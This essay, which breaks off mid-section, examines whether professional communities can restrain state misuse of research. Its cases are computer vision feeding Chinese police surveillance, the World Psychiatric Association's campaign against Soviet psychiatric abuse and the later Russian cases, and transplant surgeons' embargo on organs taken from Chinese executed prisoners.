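# Can Scientific and Professional Communities Constrain State Misuse of AI Research?

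## How research reaches state agencies and where a profession can intervene

State misuse of research is a government's use of research to repress, persecute or unlawfully watch people, under any political system. Psychiatrists, surgeons, geneticists and computer scientists have all seen governments misuse their fields, and some of them took part. These professions largely run their own affairs. Their members edit journals, organise conferences, train students and choose whom to work with. Their professional associations set ethical rules and can suspend or expel members who break them.

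Several of these communities have used these powers to oppose state abuses. Psychiatrists opposed the Soviet Union's confinement of dissidents in mental hospitals, and transplant surgeons opposed the use of executed prisoners' organs in China. More recently, scientists have pressed journals to withdraw studies of the DNA of Chinese minorities and of software that picks out Uyghur faces. It is hard to judge whether any of this constrains a government, partly because people use "success" to mean three different results: journals stop publishing a kind of paper, researchers stop doing the work, or the government stops the abuse. A journal can withdraw a paper while the research and the abuse continue.

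### From a conference paper to a police system

Computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, shows how many people and organizations research can pass through before it reaches a police force. The path below combines documented steps from different cases rather than following a single algorithm from start to finish.

The route to state agencies begins with a paper at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading venue. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023) quotes one such paper that lists "people monitoring in public areas" among the uses of its method, next to smart homes and traffic control. The researchers who wrote that paper chose its topic and data, and other researchers reviewed and accepted it. At this stage, the profession controls everything except the funding.

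A company's engineers then read the paper, which is publicly available online, and cite it in a patent application. One patent in the same collection covers the identification and counting of "objects such as people and vehicles". Patent examiners rule on the application, and the cited researchers have no say. Next, the company's managers decide whether to build a product. In China they must register new software with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. At this stage the profession can influence only the engineers, whom it trained and who may care what their peers think.

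State agencies then buy the technology. On 29 August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, signed a contract with an AI firm for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found the contract in a government procurement database. Police and local officials made the decision to buy. Security officials also decide what happens after the sale, when they connect face recognition to other records. In Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, the authorities' Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from cameras, WiFi and police checkpoints and flags individuals as "risky" (Barez, Friend and colleagues, *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*).

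Along this path, the profession has the most control at the stage where there is least to object to. A reviewer sees a method for tracking moving objects, and the police detain someone with its help years later and several organisations away. Kalluri and colleagues use an estimate of three to four years for the step from paper to patent alone.

### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

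Kalluri and colleagues set out to measure how much of the field's research gets through the first part of this path. They collected more than 19,000 CVPR papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a summary for journalists, has the same sample sizes, and the Nature Asia press release has the same main percentages.

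The team did two analyses. In the first, six readers, some of them computer vision specialists and some outsiders, read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, including the figures. They drew these at random as pairs, ten for each year, from the period since 2010. They coded each document by the most specific kind of human data its authors sought: body parts such as faces, whole bodies, spaces where people live and move, or other traces of a person's life. Two further codes covered documents that didn't specify a target and documents that dealt only with non-human things. Half of the documents had more than one coder, and the coders settled differences by discussion.

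In the sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents extracted data about bodies and body parts. Only one paper and one patent dealt solely with something non-human.

For the second analysis, the team compiled a list of words that signal a human target. They tested each word by reading ten patents that contained it and dropped ambiguous words such as "store", which usually meant computer storage. They counted any patent with at least one word from the final list as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from half for 1990s papers to 79% for 2010s papers. The number of papers cited by any patent also more than tripled, from 664 to 2,327, so the number cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. Institutions in the United States produced the most papers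 cited by surveillance patents, followed by Chinese institutions.

At 74% of institutions with at least ten papers used in patents, most of those papers were used in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. This makes professional pressure harder to apply, because surveillance use is common across the field and not limited to a few rogue laboratories that a profession could shun.

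How alarming this is depends on what counts as surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. Under that definition, a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians may well count alongside one for tracking protesters, and the headline figures do not separate police buyers from shops or carmakers. The counting rule also raises the share of papers, because a paper counts if even one patent citing it contains one listed word, which makes papers cited by many patents more likely to qualify. Counted by patents, the share is nearer half, a little over 11,000 of the 23,000. Other errors work in the opposite direction. The database that links patents to papers catches only about 78% of the citations, and human readers found human data in far more patents than the word list did, though in a more recent sample.

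A larger gap is that companies patent many things they never build, let alone sell. The study is strong evidence that published computer vision is useful for watching people, but it provides little evidence of how often governments misuse it.

One of its less quoted findings, that authors often write "objects" when they mean people, matters more for reviewers. One paper on classifying objects does not mention humans in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure includes the classes "person" and "person sitting". A conference that screened papers by their stated purpose would not flag this one.

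### Domestic firms and police demand

Even if a profession managed to withhold its work, the state could still turn to domestic firms, and China has many. Beraja and three other economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. They matched these firms to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 contracts with public security bodies, a category they define broadly to include police, border control and "smart city" offices. About 14% of the firms had won at least one of these security contracts. To measure political unrest, the economists used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

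Their first question was whether local authorities buy face recognition because of unrest. The basic model is a regression over prefectures, the administrative level below the province, and quarters of the year:

AI purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + quarter effect + prefecture effect + local controls + error

Here i stands for a prefecture and t for a quarter. The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between prefectures, such as a long-standing taste for technology, and the quarter effect removes anything that happened across the whole country at once. The coefficient β measures whether a prefecture buys more than usual in the quarter after it has more unrest than usual. The estimate was about 0.20, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter.

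Something else could still drive both unrest and purchasing, so the economists also made an estimate using only the part of unrest that could be predicted from local weather. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people gather but gives a police department no other obvious reason to buy software. They used a statistical procedure to select the useful predictors from 18 weather variables, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger estimate, between about 0.35 and 0.38. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose after unrest.

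It is harder to establish whether the systems then suppress protest, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most. Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly protest-friendly weather led to actual protest in places with more and less police AI already installed. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. This result is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the analysis, but at the 5% level once they control for population. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no detectable difference, which is some evidence that the result reflects policing and not well-run, high-tech cities. News reports from a censored country are an imperfect record of protest, but Beraja and colleagues reply that the censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and that protests, demands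 and threats all show the same pattern.

Police contracts also pay for further innovation by the firms. Beraja and colleagues estimate that in the two years after a first police contract from a prefecture with recent high unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and its chance of starting to export tripled. Much of the additional software was commercial, with no police use. The researchers do not think, however, that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression.

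The number of domestic firms doesn't show how much they depend on foreign science, because a Chinese engineer can use a method from Stanford as easily as one from Beijing. But it does suggest that attempts to deny states this technology would fail. If one firm's staff refused a police contract, thousands of competitors could bid for it using the same published methods. Governments without such an industry can buy from abroad, and the economists traced 176 export deals by the Chinese firms. Foreign researchers probably have more influence over things a state cannot download, such as hands-on training or international recognition.

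### What a profession can withhold

Publication is the most obvious point where a profession can intervene. Editors and reviewers can refuse a paper or withdraw it later. This hurts a scientist at a police institute who needs papers for promotion much more than it hurts the police force. Membership of an association matters for similar reasons, and more so when a government cares about its country's standing in the discipline. Refusing to collaborate or to accept trainees hinders a state most where skill passes from person to person, as in surgery, and least where a paper and its code are enough.

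Researchers can also withhold their own labour. In *The implicated scientist*, which is mainly about weapons, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge AI researchers to turn down military money and collaborations where they can, and to use open letters, strikes and whistleblowing. They concede that a tenured professor can influence funding and partnerships, while a junior researcher has few options and a foreign student may run extra risks by protesting. They also note that large technology companies contribute around a quarter of the publications at AI conferences. Researchers employed by these companies presumably depend less on academic approval than postdocs do.

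Reputation matters throughout this process. When members of a field publicly refuse to take part in a practice, they show colleagues, journalists and officials that the field considers it disgraceful, even if the state loses nothing practical.

Governments, not the profession, control purchasing, police powers, export controls and sanctions lists. The profession also cannot take back research it has already published, and it does not control much of the money. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI spending grew from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, about 95% of the federal total.

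Secrecy is a further obstacle, even in democracies. Barez and colleagues list risk-scoring systems that parliamentarians learned of only through leaks, among them a Dutch model for detecting welfare fraud and an American programme for scoring air travellers. They also point to the national security exemption in the EU's AI Act. Journal editors have little chance of seeing systems that are hidden even from legislators.

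### Retraction and consent

Journal editors can formally withdraw, or retract, a published paper. The paper usually stays readable but is marked as retracted. The process normally starts when a reader writes to the editor. The editor asks the authors to respond and, if the complaint is about consent, to produce the consent forms and an ethics committee's approval. The editor may also ask the authors' institution to investigate.

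Most large publishers follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals, editors and publishers, which revised its guidance in 2025. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, an editor should correct small errors that don't change the conclusions, and retract a paper when there is clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct, which includes unethical research. If the concern is credible but the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an expression of concern, a public warning attached to the paper.

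Editors should act as soon as they are convinced that a retraction is warranted. COPE's new guidelines list reasons that should not delay them, including uncooperative authors or institutions and unfinished institutional investigations, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. This is probably the most useful change for research done on behalf of a state, because the institution may be the agency that took the samples. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has exposed many flawed papers, welcomed the change but also wanted a deadline. He told Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months to appear after the decision to retract.

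The procedure still fits state abuse rather badly. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. A study of DNA that police took by force may be accurate. An editor can retract it as unethical, but the method still works and a police laboratory can go on using it.

COPE hears complaints only about its member editors, journals and publishers, and it does not undertake investigations. It can hear a complaint that a member journal mishandled evidence about a police laboratory, but not a complaint about the laboratory itself. A subcommittee can then recommend steps to the journal and, if the journal does not respond adequately, refer the case to COPE's trustees. Sanctions are a last resort because, according to COPE's *Sanctions Process Flowchart* (2019), COPE loses its leverage over a member once it removes that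 member.

The standard for consent comes from medicine. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Under the Declaration, medical research on people who are able to consent requires their voluntary agreement, given after researchers have told them about its aims, methods, risks and funding. They may refuse, or withdraw later, without reprisal. If a person depends on the researcher or may be agreeing under duress, someone independent of that relationship must ask for consent. A police officer collecting blood from a detainee probably could not meet that condition. The rules also cover research on identifiable human tissue and data, and editors should reject reports of research that violates them.

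The World Medical Association last revised the Declaration of Helsinki in 2024, and its *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* lists recognition of participants' vulnerability among the changes. The Declaration is not law and takes effect when ethics committees and journals apply it. Because it covers medical research, critics can hold geneticists who work with human samples to it, but a computer scientist who collects photographs of faces from the internet mostly works outside its scope.

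### Five questions for each case

Researchers have tried to restrain states in several fields, and differences between those fields make some forms of pressure far more promising than others. Five questions cover most of these differences.

1. Can outsiders observe the abuse? Scientific papers help here, because authors have to describe where their samples or images came from. A police database that never appears in a paper may leave critics with only leaks and the testimony of victims.

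2. Does the state need the profession's help or approval? Help means skills or materials that officials cannot easily get elsewhere. Approval means recognition, which some governments want badly enough to bargain for. The Heilongjiang police needed a supplier, and nothing in the contract suggests that they cared what CVPR reviewers thought.

3. Does the profession control something scarce? A place in the only world body of a discipline is scarce. An algorithm that anyone can download is not, and neither is a contractor with thousands of rivals.

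4. Will enough of its members act together? One journal's refusal means little if the next one accepts the paper. Members also have to agree on the facts, and some of them will have grants, jobs or colleagues to lose.

5. Is there a stated way back? Officials have little reason to change a practice if the penalty will stay whatever they do. A profession that wants a change in conduct has to name the change, say who will verify it, and be willing to lift the penalty once it has happened.

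## Expulsion from a professional association: Soviet psychiatry

Between 1971 and 1989, psychiatrists in several Western countries tried to stop the Soviet Union from confining political dissidents as mental patients. They applied pressure mainly through the Soviet psychiatric society's membership in the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), the international federation of national psychiatric societies. The Soviet society resigned in 1983 to avoid expulsion and rejoined conditionally in 1989. By then the Soviet authorities had freed many of the dissidents, and some campaigners concluded that expulsion had worked.

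### How psychiatric confinement worked

A typical case began with an arrest for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" or for slandering the state. Investigators sent the prisoner for a compulsory examination, usually at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, the leading centre of forensic psychiatry. If the psychiatrists there found him mentally ill, a court held a brief trial in his absence and ordered indefinite treatment. He then went to a special psychiatric hospital run by the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which also ran the police. According to Human Rights Watch's 1990 newsletter *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*, hundreds of dissidents went through this process.

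The diagnosis was often "sluggish schizophrenia". Andrei Snezhnevsky, whose Moscow School dominated Soviet psychiatry, taught that schizophrenia could start with mild symptoms and get worse only later. A patient with the sluggish form could live an almost normal life. The symptoms could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance", according to Robert van Voren's *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011). Van Voren is a Dutch academic and expert on the campaign who also took part in it as an activist, smuggling documents out of the USSR in the 1980s.

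Foreign researchers could see that Moscow's diagnoses were unusual. In a 1973 World Health Organization study of schizophrenia, a computer program reclassified Moscow's cases as non-psychotic far more often than cases from any other country. Soviet specialists were slow to give up the concept of sluggish schizophrenia. In March 1989 Anatoly Smulevich, one of its main researchers, told visiting Americans that 38.1% of schizophrenics had the sluggish form and that "anti-Soviet thinking" was among its symptoms, as van Voren recounts in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021).

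The authorities had good reasons to prefer a hospital to a labour camp. They could hold a patient for as long as he kept his opinions, and they didn't have to answer the opinions of someone they had declared insane. At a hearing of the U.S. House Committee on Foreign Affairs, published as *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (1984), the State Department official Charles Fairbanks suggested that Stalin's successors also wanted to show the world that they no longer held political prisoners, and that openly political sentences embarrassed them. He also thought that officials liked to avoid normal trials. In *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (2016), van Voren doubts this because in many cases officials followed the same legal procedures as in an ordinary prosecution.

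Estimates of the scale vary. A Serbsky Institute employee counted 370 people whom investigators had sent to its political department since 1961 on the two political charges, but he admitted that dissidents also faced other charges, such as hooliganism. Van Voren's organisation had detailed records of more than a thousand victims, and he puts the total in the thousands. Soviet archives show that the country's leaders knew what kind of people the system was treating as ill. In January 1970 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, sent the Politburo a report from the Krasnodar region on dangerous mental patients. The report listed people who had tried to leave the country or start new political parties among these patients, and it called for hospitalising 11,000 to 12,000 people in a region with 3,785 beds.

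Van Voren thinks that the leaders of Soviet psychiatry knew what they were doing, but that most ordinary psychiatrists, who had no contact with foreign colleagues, sincerely believed that opponents of the regime were ill.

### The first evidence and the Mexico City congress

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky leaked to the West photocopies of psychiatric reports on six confined people. He asked Western psychiatrists to discuss the subject at their next international congress. A court sent him to prison for this, and the authorities deported him in 1976.

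Also in 1971, Semyon Gluzman, a 25-year-old Ukrainian psychiatrist, studied the case of Pyotr Grigorenko, a general whom the authorities had confined after he became a dissident. Gluzman concluded that Grigorenko was sane and had been confined for political reasons. In 1972 a court sentenced Gluzman to seven years in a labour camp and three years of exile. In the camp he and Bukovsky wrote a manual teaching dissidents how to avoid a psychiatric diagnosis. According to *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry*, Gluzman's imprisonment did much to push Western psychiatric associations to act.

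Anatoly Koryagin, another Soviet psychiatrist, belonged to a small group that investigated political abuse of psychiatry. *The Lancet* published his article "Unwilling Patients" in 1981. The authorities imprisoned every member of the group and later stripped Koryagin of his citizenship after he emigrated to Switzerland. Western critics needed people like Gluzman and Koryagin because Soviet officials answered every complaint by saying that foreigners did not understand the patients or the Soviet system of classification. It was harder to say this about doctors trained in the Soviet system.

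The WPA's 1971 congress in Mexico City took no action on Bukovsky's files. Delegates wanted fuller documentation and also rejected a proposal for an ethics committee. The next year the WPA circulated an American statement against the confinement of dissidents, and no member society responded. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* (Kosenko and Steger, 2023) uses German archives to explain why Western psychiatrists held back. Détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs, had made scientific exchange possible, and many of them did not want to condemn Soviet colleagues before establishing the facts. The Soviet psychiatrist Marat Vartanyan also sat on the WPA's executive committee.

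A visit to the Serbsky Institute in October 1973 shows how a friendlier approach could go wrong. Before the trip, the West German psychiatrist Gerd Huber asked the WPA's secretary general, Denis Leigh, to back an international commission to examine the confined dissidents. Leigh refused, partly because no national society had complained. Thirteen Western psychiatrists then accepted a Soviet invitation to the institute, where they discussed six sets of medical records and helped examine one dissident. They reached no firm conclusion, but Soviet propagandists claimed that Western experts had confirmed the diagnoses. Leigh later had to explain that the visitors had gone in a personal capacity.

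### The Honolulu votes and the resignation

The WPA took a harder line at its next congress, in Honolulu in 1977, where it adopted the Declaration of Hawaii, the first international code of ethics for psychiatrists. Clarence Blomquist, a Swedish professor of medical ethics, drafted the code and tried to balance a European tradition in which the doctor decides what is good for the patient with the American emphasis on the patient's rights. The code required informed consent, confidentiality and an independent check on compulsory treatment, and barred psychiatrists from taking part in compulsory treatment of people without a psychiatric illness.

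The Soviet delegation was happy to sign this code. Soviet psychiatrists maintained that the dissidents were ill, so by their own account they were not breaking the rule. A general code could not settle the dispute while the accused doctors also controlled the diagnosis.

Two other votes dealt with this problem more directly. Delegates voted 90 to 88 to censure the Soviet Union and 121 to 66 to create a committee to review complaints of abuse in any country, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat*. The Polish and Romanian delegates stayed away from the censure vote. If both had voted against the motion, it would probably have tied at best.

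The Soviet side complained, with some justification, about the voting system, which gave each society between one and thirty votes depending on how much it paid into the WPA's budget. The USSR Ministry of Health's internal report *World Psychiatric Congress* (1977) called the resolution defamatory and claimed a "moral victory". According to the report, Soviet officials had tried to avoid the censure by preparing counter-arguments to Western publications and sending psychiatrists to four allied countries to agree on a common position. Afterwards they sent leading psychiatrists abroad to give the Soviet version of events.

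Soviet officials gave the new review committee almost nothing, so the campaigners turned to the national societies, which could vote. Peter Reddaway, a British political scientist, collected evidence from couriers and other sources and used it to persuade those societies to demand the Soviets' expulsion. According to van Voren's obituary *Peter Reddaway, PhD* (2025), Reddaway's reports to Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists were especially important in keeping up the pressure.

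Some American psychiatrists opposed expulsion. Walter Reich thought the WPA was a valuable place to confront Soviet psychiatrists, and that outside it they would have no reason to hear criticism or receive visitors. Lawrence Kolb, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, also argued for engagement, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry* (2016).

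The Soviet society resigned from the WPA on 31 January 1983, some months before the Vienna congress was due to vote on its membership, and blamed a "slanderous campaign". Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American association, later said that the vote would have been close but he believed the Soviets would have lost.

### The American inspection and the return at Athens

Six years later, in February and March 1989, the Soviet government let a group of American psychiatrists, lawyers and other specialists examine patients they suspected were political prisoners. The Americans chose four hospitals, two of them special hospitals, only a week before they arrived, according to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*. Their original list had 37 names, but four dropped out for reasons such as death or emigration. The authorities discharged 17 of the remaining 33 people before or during the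 visit.

The delegation interviewed 27 current and former patients and concluded that the authorities had detained most of them for political reasons. Of the fifteen still in hospital, nine had severe psychotic disorders and six had no mental disorder by American or international standards. One of the six left hospital the day after the delegation went home. Patients also had very weak legal protections. Commissions were supposed to review each case twice a year, but a review usually took less than ten minutes.

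The team did not publish its highly critical report until July. The WPA's executive committee had arranged a provisional membership for the Soviets in May, and many national societies had decided how to vote before they could read the findings.

At the WPA's congress in Athens that October, even the societies that opposed the Soviet return agreed that it could happen under certain conditions. Four Western societies secured a debate between the official Soviet delegation and Gluzman. He relied on Soviet newspapers and magazines, which by then had published criticism of the abuse and the confession of a KGB colonel who had taken part in it. The Soviet psychiatrists denied everything. Yury Reshetov, a Foreign Ministry official who was effectively running their delegation, first conceded only that abuse "could have taken place". After Western doctors told him that the Soviets would not be readmitted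 without an acknowledgement, he accepted a statement that past political conditions had "created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred", including for political reasons. He negotiated it without the Soviet psychiatrists in the room.

The Soviet society also wrote a letter withdrawing its 1983 accusation of slander, and the letter helped to win over the British. The society accepted that victims could have their cases reviewed in cooperation with the WPA, and that nobody should use the official register of psychiatric patients against the people on it. A WPA team would inspect the country within a year, and if it found continuing political abuse, a special assembly would consider suspending the society. Delegates approved the society's return by 291 votes to 45, with 19 abstentions. Koryagin left the WPA in protest because he did not want to share an organisation with Soviet "criminals".

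The Soviet delegates then tried to weaken what they had signed. One asked the WPA to change "occurred" to "may have occurred", but it refused. In interviews at home, the delegates presented the vote as a triumph and left out the conditions. The WPA inspection took place in 1991, later than the agreement required. Human Rights Watch thought the WPA had given up its leverage too early, since the officials responsible for the abuse were still in charge and now had less reason to reform.

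### Testing the claim that expulsion worked

Van Voren argues that pressure through the World Psychiatric Association worked because loss of face played an important part in ending the abuse. He adds that the pressure didn't hurt ordinary Soviet psychiatrists, because they already had no access to world psychiatry.

The dates of the releases do not fit a simple version of this argument. The number of known political prisoners in psychiatric detention stayed between 200 and 300 for many years before 1986, so neither the 1977 censure nor the 1983 resignation produced a visible fall. The authorities released about 70 people in 1986 and 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and another 30 to 40 in 1988 and 1989, during and after the negotiations over the American visit.

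The leaders of Soviet psychiatry do not seem to have been eager to return to the WPA either. In January 1988 Georgy Morozov, the director of the Serbsky Institute, said they would not apply unless the WPA changed its voting system. Health Ministry officials wanted an apology.

The pressure for reform came from diplomats. Reddaway (1989), who had been a member of the American delegation, told a US commission in *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* that the Soviet Foreign Ministry had been trying for nearly three years to improve the country's human rights image, and that psychiatric abuse was among the things that damaged it most. In his view, politicians had forced a timid reform on a hostile Ministry of Health, and perhaps 10% of what was necessary had happened. The government also wanted a good result from the Vienna conference on European security and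 human rights, where political prisoners were a major issue. The WPA was therefore one of several sources of foreign pressure.

Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, explains when the releases began better than it explains who was released. Reddaway observed that the authorities had mostly freed dissidents known in the West, while they continued to confine people unknown there. One of these was Yu. I. Sobolev, a former timber yard director who had expressed unwelcome ideas at an election meeting in early 1989. At about the time of the American visit, a local party secretary telephoned the deputy police chief, who telephoned a psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist committed Sobolev to hospital without having seen him. Reddaway suspected that Moscow had secretly told local officials to release anyone whose case leaked abroad.

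The clearest sign of the WPA's own influence came in the autumn of 1989. Five of the patients whom the Americans had found sane were still in hospital months after the visit, and the authorities released four of them at the time of the Athens congress. The risk that the application would fail also led to an official admission that the psychiatrists themselves had refused to make.

The Ministry of Health's 1977 report shows that Soviet officials cared about their standing in the profession long before Gorbachev. But they responded with better propaganda, and the report is too early to explain releases that started nine years later. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. The campaign made psychiatric abuse a diplomatic liability, which began to matter once the Soviet government wanted Western goodwill. Without the campaign, the Foreign Ministry would have had less reason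 to pick out psychiatry and no lists of names to work from. But if Gorbachev had not come to power, the Soviet society could have stayed outside the WPA for many more years while the hospitals continued the abuse. The practice almost stopped when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so it is impossible to know whether the Athens conditions would have been enough to end it.

### New codes and new cases

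The campaign had a more certain effect on psychiatry's own rules. The WPA set up committees on ethics and on abuse, replaced the Declaration of Hawaii with the Declaration of Madrid in 1996, and adopted a new code in 2020. National societies have done less. Bloch, Kenn and Lim (2022), in *Codes of ethics for psychiatrists*, looked for codes among the WPA's 143 member societies and found 15, including a Russian one. Only three societies appeared to have used their code to investigate a member. In 2021 the WPA congratulated Smulevich on his ninetieth birthday and praised his contribution to psychiatry, which disgusted van Voren.

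Reports from China received much less attention than the Soviet cases. Van Voren describes political abuse of psychiatry there as frequent and continuing throughout this century. Many victims are petitioners who travel to Beijing to complain about local officials and end up in a psychiatric hospital. He notes that the abuse in China did not alert the world to the problem, and that interest revived only with individual cases in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. One reason may be that few people abroad know the petitioners' names, whereas Bukovsky and Reddaway could supply detailed files on prominent dissidents.

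In Russia, individual cases of political abuse of psychiatry became more common after 2000, though van Voren, writing in 2016, saw no systematic repression. Courts have ordered more political defendants into treatment since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Resurgent trends in punitive psychiatry in the Russian Federation* (Smith, van Voren and Liebrenz, 2024) cites research that identified 34 cases after the invasion, 21 of which involved coercive treatment. By June 2026, the Russian legal aid group OVD-Info had counted at least 84 political defendants ordered into compulsory treatment since 2022.

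Observers disagree about whether this is a return to Soviet practice. Mariana Katzarova, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Russia, said that punitive psychiatry "has returned as a tool against anti-war voices", according to Reuters' *Russia revives Soviet-era tactics to quash dissent, says UN expert* (2025). Two researchers from the human rights project APUS, which spent two years interviewing prisoners, lawyers and psychiatrists, are more cautious in Meduza's *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* (2026). They found that doctors relied on defendants' existing medical histories instead of inventing diagnoses. They also pointed out that the state can silence critics with prison terms and fines, and one of them thought that cases had increased simply because there were more political prosecutions. Even so, conditions in the wards are brutal, with routine restraints and forced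 sedation. Independent researchers cannot enter the wards and patients' files are sealed, so neither side can show how many patients are ill.

### Russian societies since 2022

The invasion of Ukraine raised the question of membership again, and professional associations answered it differently. In the *Appeal to the WPA President and Executive Committee* (2022), the leaders of the Ukrainian Psychiatric Association asked the WPA to suspend the Russian society. They objected to Russian psychiatrists' silence about the war and did not mention the confinement of dissidents.

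The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) urged Russia to stop its military activities (*Message from the WPA Executive Committee*, 2022) but kept the Russian society as a member. Petr Morozov, the WPA's secretary general until his death in July 2022, was also vice-president of the Russian society (*In Memory of Professor Petr Viktorovitch Morozov*). The European Psychiatric Association initially condemned the war while describing itself as "apolitical and neutral", in a statement that the Portuguese psychiatric society, SPPSM, endorsed. It later suspended the Russian society. Smith and colleagues reported in July 2024 that the suspension was in force and that the Russian society still belonged to the WPA. It is unclear whether either position has changed since.

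Psychologists went further when the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) voted unanimously on 1 June 2022 to expel the Russian Psychological Society. EFPA (2022) explained that the society had not acknowledged the human rights aspects of the war in its communications with the federation. Some members had argued for continuing to cooperate because many Russian psychologists might oppose the war. EFPA later confirmed that it had stopped working with the society, and the statement is still on its website in 2026.

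The expulsion has had no obvious effect on the Russian society's conduct. In October 2023 its governing body approved a branch in occupied Donetsk, according to the National Psychological Association of Ukraine's *Open Letter of Four National Psychological Associations to the International Psychological Community* (2026). The society can evidently also still find a platform outside EFPA, a European federation. The four associations wrote because one of the society's leaders was due to give a keynote address in Florence in July 2026, at the world congress of the International Association of Applied Psychology. EFPA's announcement expressed hope for better times but set no conditions for the society's return, whereas the Soviet psychiatrists at Athens had a list of things to do.

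### Van Voren's case for contact

Although van Voren defends the campaign against Soviet psychiatry, he doubts that isolation would work now. Psychiatrists in Russia and China can, at least in theory, follow foreign work and attend international meetings, and their governments cannot cut them off completely. He would rather increase contact, train psychiatrists in ethics and human rights, and translate important texts into local languages. He estimates that 80 to 90% of ordinary Russian psychiatrists know no second language, which makes it easier for their leaders to pretend that sluggish schizophrenia is an accepted diagnosis elsewhere.

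Van Voren can point to his own work with Gluzman in Ukraine. Gluzman founded the Ukrainian Psychiatric Association in January 1991 and put three senior officials of the old system on its board, because he thought an organisation of dissidents alone would achieve nothing. The two men's publishing house brought out translations of 139 books and manuals, and Gluzman helped to write the country's 1998 law on psychiatric care, as van Voren recalls in *In memoriam* (2026). But they did most of this in an independent Ukraine, where they didn't face a government determined to confine its critics.

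Training also assumes that doctors make the important decisions. The APUS researchers told Meduza that in Russia security officials often determine how harshly a hospital treats a prisoner, and that an investigator may come in and explain what he wants. A psychiatrist who has read the international literature might still feel unable to refuse. Reddaway was less inclined to excuse such doctors, noting in 1989 that many Soviet psychiatrists given such orders had found ways to avoid complicity without doing anything heroic.

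## Refusing papers, speakers and trainees: transplant medicine in China

Transplant surgeons put pressure on China without expelling a national society. From 2006, several of their associations and journals refused papers, speakers and trainees connected with organs from executed prisoners, though most stayed in contact with Chinese colleagues. This kind of refusal, limited to one abusive practice, is called an academic embargo. For years, many journals did little to enforce it. After the embargo began, the Chinese government announced an end to the use of executed prisoners' organs and set up a system of voluntary donation. Foreign experts disagree about to what extent the practice has ended.

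### Why condemned prisoners cannot consent

Tibell (2007), who chaired the ethics committee of The Transplantation Society (TTS), the field's main international body, explains the society's reasoning in *The Transplantation Society's Policy on Interactions With China*. TTS holds that a donor must decide freely and with enough information. Even if officials told a condemned prisoner and his family everything about the operation, nobody could establish that they had agreed freely. TTS also holds that doctors should not take part in executions.

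Chinese hospitals advertised online to foreign patients, and some guaranteed a second transplant within weeks if the first organ failed. Tibell feared that the income from these patients might affect how courts used the death sentence.

In transplant research, the patient who receives the organ has to agree to the study, and the donor has to have agreed to the donation. A hospital's ethics committee can check the patient's consent without ever asking about the donor's.

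### What China has admitted and what it denies

In 2001 a Chinese surgeon who had defected told the US Congress that he had helped remove skin from executed prisoners. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called this "sensational lies" and said that most organs came from voluntary donors. Officials first admitted using prisoners' organs in late 2005, according to *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, 2019). A regulation issued by six state bodies had allowed the practice since 1984.

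Official figures indicate that nearly all the organs transplanted in China came from prisoners. Chinese hospitals performed about 120,000 transplants between 1977 and 2009, but the country had had at most 130 voluntary deceased donors by the end of 2009. The head of China's transplant sector wrote in 2007 that about 95% of transplants used organs from prisoners.

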